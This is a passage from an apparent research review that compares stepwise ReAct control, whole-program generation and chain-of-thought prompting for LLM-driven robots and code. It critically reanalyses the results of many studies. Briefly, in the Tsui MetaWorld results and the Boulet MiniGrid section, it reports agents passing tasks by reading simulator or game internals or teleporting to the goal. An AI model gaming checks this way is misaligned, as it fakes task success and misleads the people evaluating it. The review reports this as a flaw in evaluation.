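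In these experiments, as in CodeAct, the model still reads the results of each program and decides what to do next. The experiments therefore support giving a stepwise agent larger actions, but they do not test a controller that runs from start to finish without the model.

### A ReAct loop whose actions are scripts

A model can write whole programs within ReAct if each action in the loop is to write and run a program. Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, used Claude Opus 4.5 this way, in software that Anthropic built for coding agents. They prompted the model to follow the ReAct cycle and deliver one script that completes the task. In each cycle the model reasons about the task, writes or edits the script, runs it in a simulator and reads the result.

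In one task, the robot had to put a bowl on a cabinet, and the first script failed to lift it. From the recorded positions, the model worked out that the gripper was pushing the bowl away as it approached. It wrote a second script to measure where the fingers were relative to the rim, then changed the approach so that the gripper came straight down. The task took five attempts. The model's reasoning changed the program for the next run, whereas under stepwise ReAct it would have guided the next movement.

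The agent solved 84.9% of 120 tasks in the LIBERO benchmark, 85.7% of 70 trials in ManiSkill3 and 96% of 50 tasks in MetaWorld. It could keep trying until a script worked or it gave up, so these are not single-attempt success rates. On the hardest ManiSkill3 tasks, it averaged about 26 simulation runs and 25 minutes. With a limit of ten attempts, the LIBERO score fell to 70.6%. The simulator also supplied the exact position of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras.

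Two of the MetaWorld scripts worked but did not count, one because it had read the simulator's internal data and the other because it had tried final positions exhaustively. The agent also failed every trial of a task that required inserting a peg precisely. Tsui and colleagues did not run the same model without instructing it to follow ReAct, so their results show that the combination can work but don't show how much the written reasoning contributes.

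### The reply from stepwise control

Defenders of stepwise control reply that a program handles only the cases its author foresaw. For example, Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of Flappy Bird after a language model had written controllers for the game. The controllers still survived to the time limit under stronger gravity and with narrower gaps. They failed when gravity pointed upwards, and adjusting the numbers in the program did not help because the rules were wrong.

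*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains the best test of this objection. Its robot tools each carry out a complete movement, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. In one condition, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 chose a tool, saw the result and chose again. In the other, the same model first inspected the scene and tried dry runs, then wrote one program that called the tools and ran without the model. The program could branch on what the tools returned instead of following a fixed list of movements.

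The stepwise agent, which decided what to do next after each call, succeeded in 28 of 50 episodes, while the programs written in advance succeeded in 12. In 17 of the paired episodes only the stepwise agent succeeded, and in one only the program did. The difference was largest in a task of swapping blocks and pressing a button, but the stepwise agent still led 19 to 11 in the other 40 episodes. Writing the whole program in advance did not reliably reduce output tokens either, and Claude Opus 5.5 used nearly twice as many per episode when it did so.

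With only five episodes per task for each model, the results for individual tasks are uncertain, but the overall difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The stepwise agent's advantage also fits the rest of the evidence better than it might seem to, because each of its steps was already a small program. Ge and colleagues had another model write the tools as code, so programs controlled the details of each movement in both conditions. In a separate comparison with four models, using these tools instead of choosing fingertip positions one at a time raised the success rate from 18.0% to 53.0%.

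*ALRM* gives a less clear answer because its test leaves out most surprises. In that study, Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues (2026) used a ReAct-style planner to divide a robot task into subtasks. For each subtask, the model either wrote one program or called tools one at a time. The scores below give half credit for partly completed tasks:

| Model | One program per subtask | One tool call at a time |
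|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 92.6%, 33 seconds | 93.5%, 83 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 90.7%, 146 seconds | 85.2%, 114 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1%, 53 seconds | 87.0%, 117 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.3%, 70 seconds | 85.2%, 162 seconds |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 84.3%, 25 seconds | 14.8%, 161 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5%, 20 seconds | 3.7%, 36 seconds |

Three of the four large models did at least slightly better with separate tool calls than with code, but took more than twice as long. The two small models did far better with code because they had trouble making several dependent calls in a row. Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues warn that one error in a program can make a whole subtask fail. But their simulator counted every correctly formatted movement as successful, so neither method had to recover from a failed grasp.

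A write-run-revise loop partly answers the objection, because the model can add a missing case after seeing the program fail. Ge and colleagues did not test this, since they gave their programs only one attempt. But the program has to fail first, and some failures, such as a robot breaking a cup, can't be undone before the next run.

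## Does reasoning first improve code that is written in one attempt?

A model that writes a whole controller before the robot moves gets no observations while it works. Ordinary programming problems are much the same, because the description contains everything the model will be told. Reasoning first can therefore help only through extra computation. Independent comparisons on such problems are less favourable to CoT than the papers that introduced it for code. Asking a model to think step by step usually raises or lowers its score by a few points. Some of the largest gains came from reasoning that another model had written.

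### Five prompts on six models

Jin and colleagues ran one of the broadest tests in December 2025. They gave six models problems from six Python benchmarks, using five prompts. One was direct, and one added "Let's think step by step". The other three supplied the model with a Self-Planning plan, a Structured CoT outline, or a long piece of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. These are average pass@1 scores in percent, with each benchmark counting equally:

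| Model writing the code | Direct | "Step by step" | Self-Planning | Structured CoT | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.6 | 44.7 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.7 | 46.5 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56.8 | 55.1 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 61.3 |
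| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 60.0 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Average | 53.8 | 52.0 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

Thinking step by step lowered the average by 1.8 points. The two weakest models gained about a point each, and the other four lost.

The averages above are recalculated from the scores on each benchmark because the published averages contain an error. They swap the direct and step-by-step figures for GPT-3.5 and the 7B model, so all six models appear to score lower with step-by-step prompting. The published averages have a mean of 54.1% for direct prompting and 51.7% for step-by-step prompting, but the paper's text gives 54.10% and 52.03%. The conclusion is much the same with any of these numbers, except that the corrected averages show that step-by-step prompting did not lower every model's score.

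Jin and colleagues also tested the prompts on HumanEval problems translated into twelve programming languages. Thinking step by step raised the average of the models' scores from 71.4% to 71.9%, although the paper's text reports a gain of 1.17 points. The effect reversed between the two tests for four of the six models. The 7B model went from a small gain to a small loss, while GPT-5 and both Qwen3 models went from losses to gains. An effect this small and inconsistent gives little reason to expect the same prompt to help or hurt on new problems.

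### The fall on BigCodeBench

The average loss in Python is 1.8 points, but it would be 0.9 points without two results from BigCodeBench, whose problems require calls to many different software libraries. On that benchmark, both Qwen3 models fell from 31.76% with direct prompting to 14.19% with step-by-step prompting.

Oddly, a model with 30 billion parameters and one with 480 billion have exactly the same two scores. They also have the same step-by-step score on HumanEval, 85.98%. This could be a coincidence or a copying error. The first two scores correspond to 47 and 21 correct answers out of 148 problems, although Jin and colleagues describe that benchmark as having about 1,140.

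Jin and colleagues suggest that these two models reason badly because they use only a small part of their parameters for each token. They did not test this, and their results in twelve languages are evidence against it, because the same prompt improved both models there. Another possibility is that the reasoning disrupted the code's format. Codex had this kind of problem in tests by Jiang and colleagues, and did much better when a second request asked for the code. Counting the programs that failed to run, rather than ran and gave wrong answers, would help settle the question.

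If the format is to blame, a robot programmer might fix the problem by asking for the code alone in a second request. This would not help if the reasoning itself is bad, because the code would follow the same bad plan.

### Plans from another model

The three prompts with supplied plans did better than direct prompting, and Jin and colleagues report an average gain of roughly 5–12%. The average gains calculated from the table are smaller, at 2.8 points for Structured CoT, 3.9 for Self-Planning and 4.7 for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which are relative gains of 5% to 9%. Only GPT-3.5 gained as much as 12 points, and only with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

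The gain also depended heavily on the model. With the supplied plans, GPT-3.5 gained 9 to 13 points and GPT-5 gained 0.2 to 1.5. In the twelve-language test, GPT-3.5 gained 15 to 21 points, while GPT-5 lost about 2.

The gain depended just as much on the benchmark. Self-Planning raised scores by 18 points on MHPP, a set of 210 handwritten problems with descriptions averaging 168 words, but by an average of only 1.1 points across the other five benchmarks. On MBPP, whose problems are short and simple, it lowered scores by 1.2 points.

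GPT-5 may have gained little because a strong model already works out a plan for itself. The experiment also has a confound that could produce the same pattern. GPT-5-Mini wrote all the Self-Planning and Structured CoT plans and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long reasoning, so GPT-3.5 got help from much stronger models, while GPT-5 got help from a smaller version of itself.

That help could be large. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 solved 68.3% of the problems when prompted directly and 95.7% when given DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same score as GPT-5 with a direct prompt. The reasoning was 2,000 to 7,000 tokens long per problem, enough to contain the whole solution, so GPT-3.5 may have had little to do except write it up. Jin and colleagues don't report how GPT-5-Mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored when writing the code themselves, so their results don't show how much GPT-3.5 added.

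In a further experiment, Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-Mini as the planner with a weaker 7-billion-parameter model trained to write plans in the same format. Their summary gives average scores on the twelve-language test of 71.9% for direct prompting, 76.7% with GPT-5-Mini's plans and 69.2% with the small model's plans. The small model's plans were less than half as long as GPT-5-Mini's, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of plan quality from that of length. It does show that the format alone isn't enough to improve on direct prompting.

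The clearest evidence on borrowed reasoning comes from a study of reasoning models. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, saved the reasoning that four models had written while solving programming problems. They then gave it to Qwen3-32B, with that model's own reasoning switched off, and asked for the code. The two sets of problems were HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, harder versions of the familiar benchmarks. These are the percentages solved:

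| Author of the reasoning | HumanEval Pro, author's own code | HumanEval Pro, Qwen3-32B's code | MBPP Pro, author's own code | MBPP Pro, Qwen3-32B's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 76.2 | 76.8 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 79.3 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.7 | 78.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 76.8 | 77.4 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

In every case, Qwen3-32B scored within 0.6 points of the model whose reasoning it had been given. Without reasoning, it averaged 71.1% on HumanEval Pro and 68.1% on MBPP Pro, so the 70B model's reasoning helped on HumanEval Pro and may have slightly hurt on MBPP Pro. A model given another model's reasoning largely inherits that model's ability, including its mistakes. To find out whether reasoning first helps its own robot's model, a team would need to have that model write the reasoning.

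A model can still make coding errors when it follows a good plan. Jin and colleagues gave larger and smaller models from the same family identical Structured CoT plans, and examined 174 cases in which only one of the two succeeded. In 107 of them, the failed program mishandled a data type or an edge case. One plan was to insert a number into a sorted list by shifting the later elements to the right. GPT-3.5's code wrote past the end of the list, while GPT-5's code made the list longer first.

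### ReAct with a syntax checker

Al Mamun, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering for Code Generation*, compared ReAct with other prompting methods on small open models. Each model generated its own reasoning, so borrowed plans did not confound the results. The researchers started with eleven models of 1 to 34 billion parameters, then dropped two that rarely produced usable output and one that used far more tokens than the rest, leaving eight. The problems were the 164 in HumanEval+ and 150 from MBPP+, versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests.

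| Prompt | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Mean | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 67.68% | 56.00% | 61.84% | 878 |
| CoT | 69.21% | 58.66% | 63.94% | 707 |
| CoT, most consistent of five answers | 71.34% | 60.17% | 65.75% | 3,530 |
| ReAct | 64.33% | 54.92% | 59.62% | 5,889 |

CoT beat direct prompting by 2.1 points, or about 50 more correct programs out of roughly 2,500. ReAct scored 2.2 points below direct prompting and used almost seven times as many tokens. Sampling five CoT answers took fewer tokens than ReAct and scored six points higher. The order was the same on a second computer, with 64.1% for CoT, 60.5% for direct prompting and 58.1% for ReAct.

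ReAct's low score is weak evidence about observations in general, because its only tool checked whether the code was valid Python. Most of the models rarely made syntax errors, so the tool's reply was nearly always the same and gave them almost no information. The four-line controller for carrying cups to the sink would pass this check, although it includes a command to put down a cup that was never picked up. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, where ReAct received test results, it scored ten points above CoT.

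The experiment measures how much a ReAct loop hurts performance when its observations are almost empty. The model has to follow a more complicated format and read a longer context, but it gets little new evidence. This may be especially hard for small models, as it was for the small versions of PaLM on factual questions.

The direct baseline is also flawed because some models reasoned under it anyway, which may make the benefit of CoT look smaller than it is. CoT used fewer tokens than direct prompting, even though it asks for extra text. Al Mamun and colleagues traced this to models trained to reason, which tended to put their reasoning inside the answer when the prompt provided no separate place for it. Models without such training used fewer tokens with the direct prompt.

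### Harder versions of the same problems

If reasoning helps by adding computation, it should help more on problems that take more steps. *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces two benchmarks that can test this. Each item pairs an existing problem with a harder one, and the model has to solve the first, then call its own solution while solving the second. A robot equivalent would be writing a function that clears and moves one cup, then using it in a program that tidies the whole kitchen.

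Yu and colleagues tested four models, all now old, with and without CoT. They also gave the models a direct prompt with one exemplar. Scores are in percent:

| Model | HumanEval Pro: direct | CoT | One exemplar | MBPP Pro: direct | CoT | One exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 78.0 | 77.4 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 70.1 | 72.0 | 80.5 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 77.5 |
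| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.9 | 71.3 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 69.8 |

On HumanEval Pro, each model solved one to nine more of the 164 problems with CoT, and the smallest model gained the most. With CoT, fewer of GPT-4o's programs failed the tests or used undefined names. The gains are small enough that some could be due to chance. On MBPP Pro, each model solved at most one more problem with CoT.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference between the benchmarks, since the models did slightly worse on MBPP Pro and so had at least as much room to improve there. A single exemplar raised MBPP Pro scores by 5 to 9 points, which suggests that many failures came from misunderstanding what the problem required. An exemplar can show the model what kind of answer will pass the tests, but reasoning can't supply a detail that the description leaves out. This explanation is a guess, since Yu and colleagues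 did not look for it, but it fits the kitchen example, where a model can work out by reasoning that it needs a loop but not what `grasp` returns on failure.

The 2026 study by Huang and colleagues found the same contrast with reasoning that comes from training instead of a prompt. Qwen3-32B has a switch that turns its reasoning on or off without changing anything else about the model. Huang and colleagues ran each setting five times and compared the average scores:

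| Task | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 76.5% | 3,318 |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 69.5% | 2,221 |
| Fixing real bugs (BugsInPy) | 3.5% | 7.9% | 3,469 |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain on HumanEval Pro runs from 2.3 to 8.5 points. On MBPP Pro it runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6, so reasoning may have made no difference there. If we treat the medians as averages, reasoning took roughly 60,000 tokens for each extra problem solved on HumanEval Pro and 160,000 on MBPP Pro.

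Much of that reasoning may be unnecessary. In one case, the model wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning, which already contained the complete function, before giving a correct 12-line program. When the researchers kept only the first half of each saved piece of reasoning, Qwen3-32B's scores mostly fell slightly, by at most 3.1 points, and no drop was statistically significant. Models that reasoned for longer were not reliably more accurate. For example, QwQ-32B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B on HumanEval Pro with about 800 fewer tokens.

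### Easy and hard problems within a benchmark

Some researchers argue that CoT makes models overthink easy problems. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a system around this idea in *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation*. A small model first rates each problem as simple or complex. Simple problems get a direct prompt with three exemplars, while complex ones get Intention CoT. In Intention CoT, the model describes the required inputs and outputs, then the algorithm's main idea and how its running time grows, before it writes the code.

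The appendix gives separate scores for the two groups, so it can be used to test the claim about overthinking. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in the study:

| Problems | Number | Direct, no exemplars | "Step by step" | Intention CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, simple | 53 | 90.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| HumanEval, complex | 111 | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| MBPP, simple | 275 | 92.8% | 90.5% | 83.7% |
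| MBPP, complex | 152 | 82.1% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| OpenEval, simple | 64 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| OpenEval, complex | 114 | 41.8% | 30.5% | 41.2% |

Relative to direct prompting, step-by-step reasoning with this model did better on simple problems than on complex ones on all three benchmarks. On OpenEval, it gained 3 points on the simple problems and lost 11 on the complex ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if overthinking were the main problem, because overthinking should hurt most on simple problems. Intention CoT lost slightly more on MBPP's simple problems than on its complex ones, but it lost at least 6 points on both. The benchmark a problem came from predicted the effect of reasoning better than the problem's difficulty rating did.

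This is also the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found with Codex, which gained most from Self-Planning on the hardest problems. Response limits might partly explain the difference, because Li and colleagues capped most responses at 300 tokens and those for one type of CoT at 600. Complex problems need longer reasoning and longer programs, so a cap would tend to cut off more of the responses to them, and an unfinished program fails its tests.

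The combined system avoids most of the losses on MBPP, where it reportedly scores 90.2% with DeepSeek-V3, against 89.0% for direct prompting. But that score is hard to reconcile with the scores of its two parts. Direct prompting with exemplars solved 93.6% of the simple problems and Intention CoT solved 75.3% of the complex ones, which gives about 87% overall. By those figures, sending the complex problems to Intention CoT would do worse than using direct prompting for every problem.

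Exemplars helped more than reasoning for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a smaller model. It solved 46.0% of HumanEval with a direct prompt, 63.7% with step-by-step prompting, and 72.7% with three exemplars and no reasoning. The direct-prompt score was unusually low, and a prompt that a model handles badly can make almost any alternative look good. Yu and colleagues list a score of 78.6% for the same model on the same benchmark. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to their use of one standard set of instructions for all models.

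On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-competition problems, exemplars made a similar difference. Direct prompting scored 33.0% without exemplars and 42.6% with them. Adding ordinary CoT lowered these scores to 29.1% and 40.6%. Intention CoT, which also used exemplars, reached 45.1%. Its 2.5-point lead over direct prompting with exemplars may come partly from sampling settings, because Li and colleagues generated its code at temperature zero and the baseline's at 0.8. The original test of Structured CoT had the same flaw.

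### Fixing code without running it

Reasoning also more than doubled a low success rate on a different kind of task, Huang and colleagues' bug-fixing test. The prompt contained a faulty function from a real Python project and, where available, the code of a test that the function failed. The model had one chance to write a replacement and could not run any code. This task resembles the rewriting step in a write-run-revise loop, though the model gets less feedback than a robot's record of its last run might provide.

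With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B fixed about 26 of the 328 bugs, up from about 11 with it off. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five runs. People also labelled a sample of reasoning from four models. When the models wrote new code, 43% of the labelled passages were about choosing an approach and 34% were about checking it. When they fixed bugs, 46% were about working out what had gone wrong and only 5% were about checking the repair. The experiment doesn't show how many more bugs Qwen3-32B could have fixed if it had been able to run the tests and try again.

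## When does an interactive task reward reasoning between steps?

A model that controls a robot one call at a time sees the result of every action, whether or not it writes reasoning in between. Few studies of robot functions have varied the reasoning while keeping the feedback the same. Bode and colleagues did so in their simulated household and found that reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

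### Four household tasks

The robot starts in the parlour, can carry two objects at once, and has 40 calls before the run ends. There are four kinds of task:

- Fetch: bring a pen from the study.
- Conditional: look for a spoon in the kitchen, then bring a pen from the study if there is one, or a comb from the bedroom if there isn't.
- Equals: for every orange in the kitchen, move a fork from the kitchen to the parlour.
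- Distribute: spread the pens so that every room has at least one.

Bode and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times per task with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20 times with GPT-4 Turbo, placing the objects at random. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at Fetch every time. These are its success rates on the other tasks, with the average time spent waiting for its replies on Equals:

| Prompt | Exemplar | Conditional | Equals | Distribute | Waiting time, Equals |
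|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only, all functions on offer | No | 90% | 85% | 45% | 24 s |
| Act-only | No | 65% | 60% | 90% | 23 s |
| Act-only, state summary | No | 90% | 65% | 90% | 32 s |
| CoT | No | 70% | 70% | 20% | 33 s |
| Act-only | Yes | 100% | 70% | 65% | 22 s |
| CoT | Yes | 100% | 65% | 80% | 26 s |
| ReAct | Yes | 100% | 95% | 70% | 66 s |
| CoT, state summary | Yes | 100% | 80% | 75% | 29 s |
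| ReAct, state summary | Yes | 100% | 100% | 50% | 72 s |

In every row except the first, the software hid functions that could not work at that moment, such as putting down an object when the gripper was empty. The state summary listed the objects the robot had found, their locations and what it was carrying. The model saw the result of each call in all nine rows, so rows that differ only in the prompt show the effect of written reasoning.

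Asking for a plan (CoT) had its largest effect on Distribute, where it cut the success rate from 90% (18 runs) to 20% (4 runs) when the prompt had no exemplar. That fall is far too large to be chance. With an exemplar, CoT raised the number of successful runs from 13 to 16. Bode and colleagues do not explain the fall. The model may have planned its moves before the robot had seen the other rooms and then kept to the plan, but it also planned first when it had an exemplar, and success rose in that case.

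Equals is the best case for ReAct. The model has to count the oranges, remember the number over a long series of trips, and stop at the right time. Writing thoughts between steps means it can keep restating how many forks are left. With an exemplar, the success rate was 70% for act-only prompting, 65% for CoT and 95% for ReAct.

However, 19 successes out of 20 for ReAct against 14 out of 20 for act-only prompting is weak evidence that ReAct is better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09 on a two-sided Fisher's exact test). The evidence that ReAct beats CoT on Equals is stronger. Counting runs with and without the state summary together, ReAct succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and CoT in 29. On Distribute, though, CoT succeeded in 31 runs and ReAct in 24.

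The exemplar was a successful Equals task, and Bode and colleagues never ran ReAct without it. ReAct's high score on Equals may therefore depend on the exemplar matching the task, just as its ALFWorld scores depended on exemplars of the right task type. Runs without the exemplar matter because the effect of CoT on Distribute reversed when the prompt included one.

ReAct's advantage on Equals also disappears with the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. With an exemplar, the model succeeded in 10 of 50 runs under act-only prompting, 8 under CoT and 5 under ReAct. Its averages over all four tasks were almost identical, at 40%, 40.5% and 41%. ReAct did clearly better only on the Conditional task with a state summary, where it scored 72% to CoT's 36%.

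In Bode and colleagues' tests with GPT-4 Turbo, CoT lowered the four-task average from 79% to 65% without an exemplar and raised it from 84% to 86% with one. ReAct averaged 91%, but only with an exemplar. Their conclusion that CoT and ReAct "improve task completion rates" therefore overstates the benefit of CoT. Their results section, which reports no clear favourite between the two methods, fits the tables better. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding an exemplar mattered much more than either kind of reasoning, raising the success rate on Fetch from 22% to 100%.

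GPT-4 Turbo could do the interactive task Conditional without written reasoning. The robot must look for the spoon before it can know what to bring, but with an exemplar the model succeeded every time under all three prompts. Once the robot knows whether there is a spoon, the instruction determines what to do next. ReAct only increased the average wait from 16 seconds to 31.

### Observations with the thoughts held constant

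The household runs kept the observations and varied the thoughts. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) nearly does the reverse. Its tasks are simulated physics puzzles in which the model chooses the position and size of a red ball, which then drops into the scene. In the catapult puzzle, the red ball has to hit a lever so that a green ball flies to a target. In the pass-the-parcel puzzle, the red ball has to roll onto a ramp and set off a mechanism.

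In the zero-shot condition, the model reads a table of the objects' positions and sizes, writes a short thought and commits to one placement. In the ReAct condition, for up to 25 turns, it writes a thought, uses a tool and reads the result. The tools can run the whole simulation, stop it partway or trace the green ball's path. The model writes thoughts in both conditions, so the difference in their results mostly measures the value of interaction.

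Switching from chain-of-thought to ReAct raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 0% to 92% on the catapult and from 6% to 56% on pass the parcel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved less, from 0% to 11% on the catapult and from 0% to 20% on pass the parcel. GPT-OSS-120B still solved no catapult puzzles with ReAct, so access to a simulator doesn't help every model.

The ReAct runs also contained more reasoning in total, but this can't explain Astra's gain on the catapult. With its reasoning effort set to high, Astra used 287,000 tokens on 50 zero-shot catapult puzzles and solved none. On 13 of them, it reached its token limit before choosing a placement.

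The catapult is hard to reason about because small changes can have large effects. In one puzzle, raising the ball's starting point by 0.5 units moved the green ball's landing point by 5.7 units, from beyond the target to behind the catapult. Apart from details such as friction, the object table and the laws of physics determine the result, so the simulator mainly supplies computation that the model cannot do reliably in words. Computation could not, however, reveal the plate on the second cup in advance.

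Interaction also gives the model more attempts. A ReAct run can include about 24 placements, and only one has to succeed. On an easier puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7% zero-shot and 63% with ReAct, while random placement scored 8%. If each random placement had an independent 8% chance of working, at least one of 24 would succeed in 86% of puzzles (1 − 0.92²⁴). The real figure would be lower if some puzzles are harder than others, but repeated guessing might still explain all of Qwen's gain.

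Guessing is a less likely explanation for Astra's 92% success rate on the catapult, where neither random placement nor Astra's zero-shot answers ever worked. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Even at that rate, 24 independent tries would solve only about 77% of the puzzles, and Astra's runs averaged 15 turns, some of which it may have spent inspecting the scene. Astra probably used the results of earlier attempts to improve its placements.

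Chandra and colleagues also tested how much feedback a model needs once it has useful knowledge. In their own method, a model turns its earlier attempts at a puzzle type into written notes, which it can use on new puzzles of that type. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a fixed set of notes and varied what it could learn while solving 50 new puzzles of each type:

| Notes | Feedback before the final result | Catapult | Pass the parcel |
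|---|---|---|---|
| No | None, one placement | 0% | 0% |
| No | Full simulator results (ReAct) | 11% | 20% |
| Yes | None, one placement | 16% | 22% |
| Yes | None, one placement after 24 turns of reasoning | 42% | 48% |
| Yes | Success or failure, up to 25 placements | 90% | 90% |
| Yes | Full simulator results | 86% | 96% |

With the notes, 24 turns of reasoning raised both success rates by 26 points, although the model received no feedback. Written reasoning can therefore help without observations if the prompt contains knowledge the model can apply. But the model usually settled on an answer in the first half of those turns and then repeated it.

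Notes about the wrong type of puzzle did not help. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 50% of puzzles of one type with the right notes, 12% with no notes, and 9% with notes whose strategies came from another type.

Sonnet reached 90% on both puzzles when told only whether each placement had worked, about the same as with full simulator results. More attempts could again explain much of this. On the catapult, Sonnet's first placement worked 16% of the time. Independent tries at that rate would take about six placements per success, and Sonnet averaged eight. On pass the parcel, its first placement worked 22% of the time, which implies between four and five placements per success, and Sonnet averaged 5.1. A program that kept sampling new placements from the model until one worked might do as well.

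Those runs therefore don't show that Sonnet learned from its failures by reasoning about them. A version of the loop without written thoughts would have tested this, but Chandra and colleagues did not include one.

### What the feedback contains

Feedback can improve the next decision only if it gives the model useful information. When the only feedback was a syntax check, for example, ReAct did slightly worse than direct prompting. Fu and colleagues compared more informative kinds of feedback when testing robot-arm programs.

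In the single-turn tests, the model wrote one program and the trial ended when that program finished. In the basic multi-turn test, the model received the program's printed output and error messages, then wrote another program that continued from wherever the robot had stopped. Most models succeeded more often in the multi-turn test. As in the physics puzzles, the gain reflects both the feedback and the extra attempts.

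Every multi-turn test allowed further attempts, so comparing them better shows how the form of feedback matters. Adding a camera image after each turn lowered success rates compared with text alone. The best results came when a separate vision-language model used the images to describe what had changed and whether the task was complete.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models have rarely learned to reason about code and images of physical tasks together, but they did not test this explanation. The second model also added computation and a judgement about whether to stop, so putting the image into words may account for only part of the improvement.

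Without images, successful models often added print statements to report where objects were, or compared the heights of two blocks to check that one was on top of the other. Revising a program after running it can depend on such checks. The directly prompted cup controller prints nothing, so the model that wrote it might get no information about the plate from running it. Printing the result of each `grasp` call would reveal the failure, and a call to `find` could then help show the cause.

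Seven of the researchers wrote single programs using the same primitives as the models, and the programs averaged 88.5% success without any model calls during the run. But the researchers had run and debugged their programs before the final test, whereas a model in a single-turn test had to get its first program right.

Boulet, Hinaut and Moulin-Frier (2025), in *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation*, varied what a model could find out while developing a controller. GPT-5-mini wrote Python controllers for 20 MiniGrid tasks, with 30 attempts at each task under each condition. The model issued one computer command at a time, and in every condition the prompt required a thought before each command.

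In all four conditions, the model could test a controller and learn its success rate. Three of them also let it read the game's source code, run its own experiments in the game, or do both. When the controller could see the whole map, the model did much worse with only the test results than with both additions. Adding just the source code helped a little, while adding just the experiments worked about as well as adding both. Experiments helped most in tasks that involved handling objects such as keys and doors.

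The source code contains the rules of the game, so a model could in principle work out what its controller would do. It can instead run an experiment and see the result for a particular position. As with the catapult, interaction seems to have helped partly by reducing how much the model had to work out by reasoning.

Success-or-failure feedback worked well in the physics puzzles, but a bare success rate was not enough here. This may be because Sonnet was choosing three numbers in the puzzles and already had notes on where to look, while a controller can fail in many more ways. A score of zero does not distinguish a controller that never finds the key from one that finds it but fails to open the door.

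When the controller received only a partial view of the map, the kind of access made no clear difference, and many tasks remained unsolved even with full access. GPT-5-mini reasoned only while writing the controller, which then ran without the model, so this result doesn't count against reasoning between actions. Boulet and colleagues did not test a model that chose each action as new parts of the map came into view.

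Their measure also makes the controllers look more reliable than a typical attempt, because they estimated the expected success rate of the best of five attempts at each task. If each attempt had a 20% chance of producing a perfect controller and otherwise produced a useless one, the average success rate would be 20%, but the best-of-five score would be 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Feedback can also lead a model towards the wrong solution. In early runs, some controllers read the game's internal data or moved the agent straight to its goal. On the hardest tasks, most successful attempts cheated this way. Boulet and colleagues then prohibited such controllers in the prompt and blocked some of the code these controllers relied on, which greatly reduced the cheating. A higher score after more rounds of feedback therefore does not always mean the controller is better.

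### What a pause costs a robot

In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of stopping to reason while a simulated robot is working. They added a hidden error to every movement command, so the robot's hand kept drifting off course. The size and direction of the error can be determined only by comparing the robot's actual motion with the commands.

They tested a trained policy, which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They also had language models control the robot alone, by writing a short script, looking at the result and writing the next one. In their own method, RoboThink, the policy moves the robot while a language model checks its motion from time to time and tells it how to compensate. These are the results for one robot arm on the LIBERO benchmark:

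| Control method | Success, constant error | Success, random error | Median time per success | Input tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 9% | 42% | 11 s | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 78% | 84% | 2.1 min | 1.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 53% | 58% | 2.3 min | 759,000 |
| Policy with advice from Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 84% | 55 s | 8,000 |

A constant error was the same in every episode, while a random one changed only between episodes. The policy needed advice after each of its first three batches of movements and then after every fourth batch. Each reply took about eight seconds, and waiting for replies made up most of the 55 seconds.

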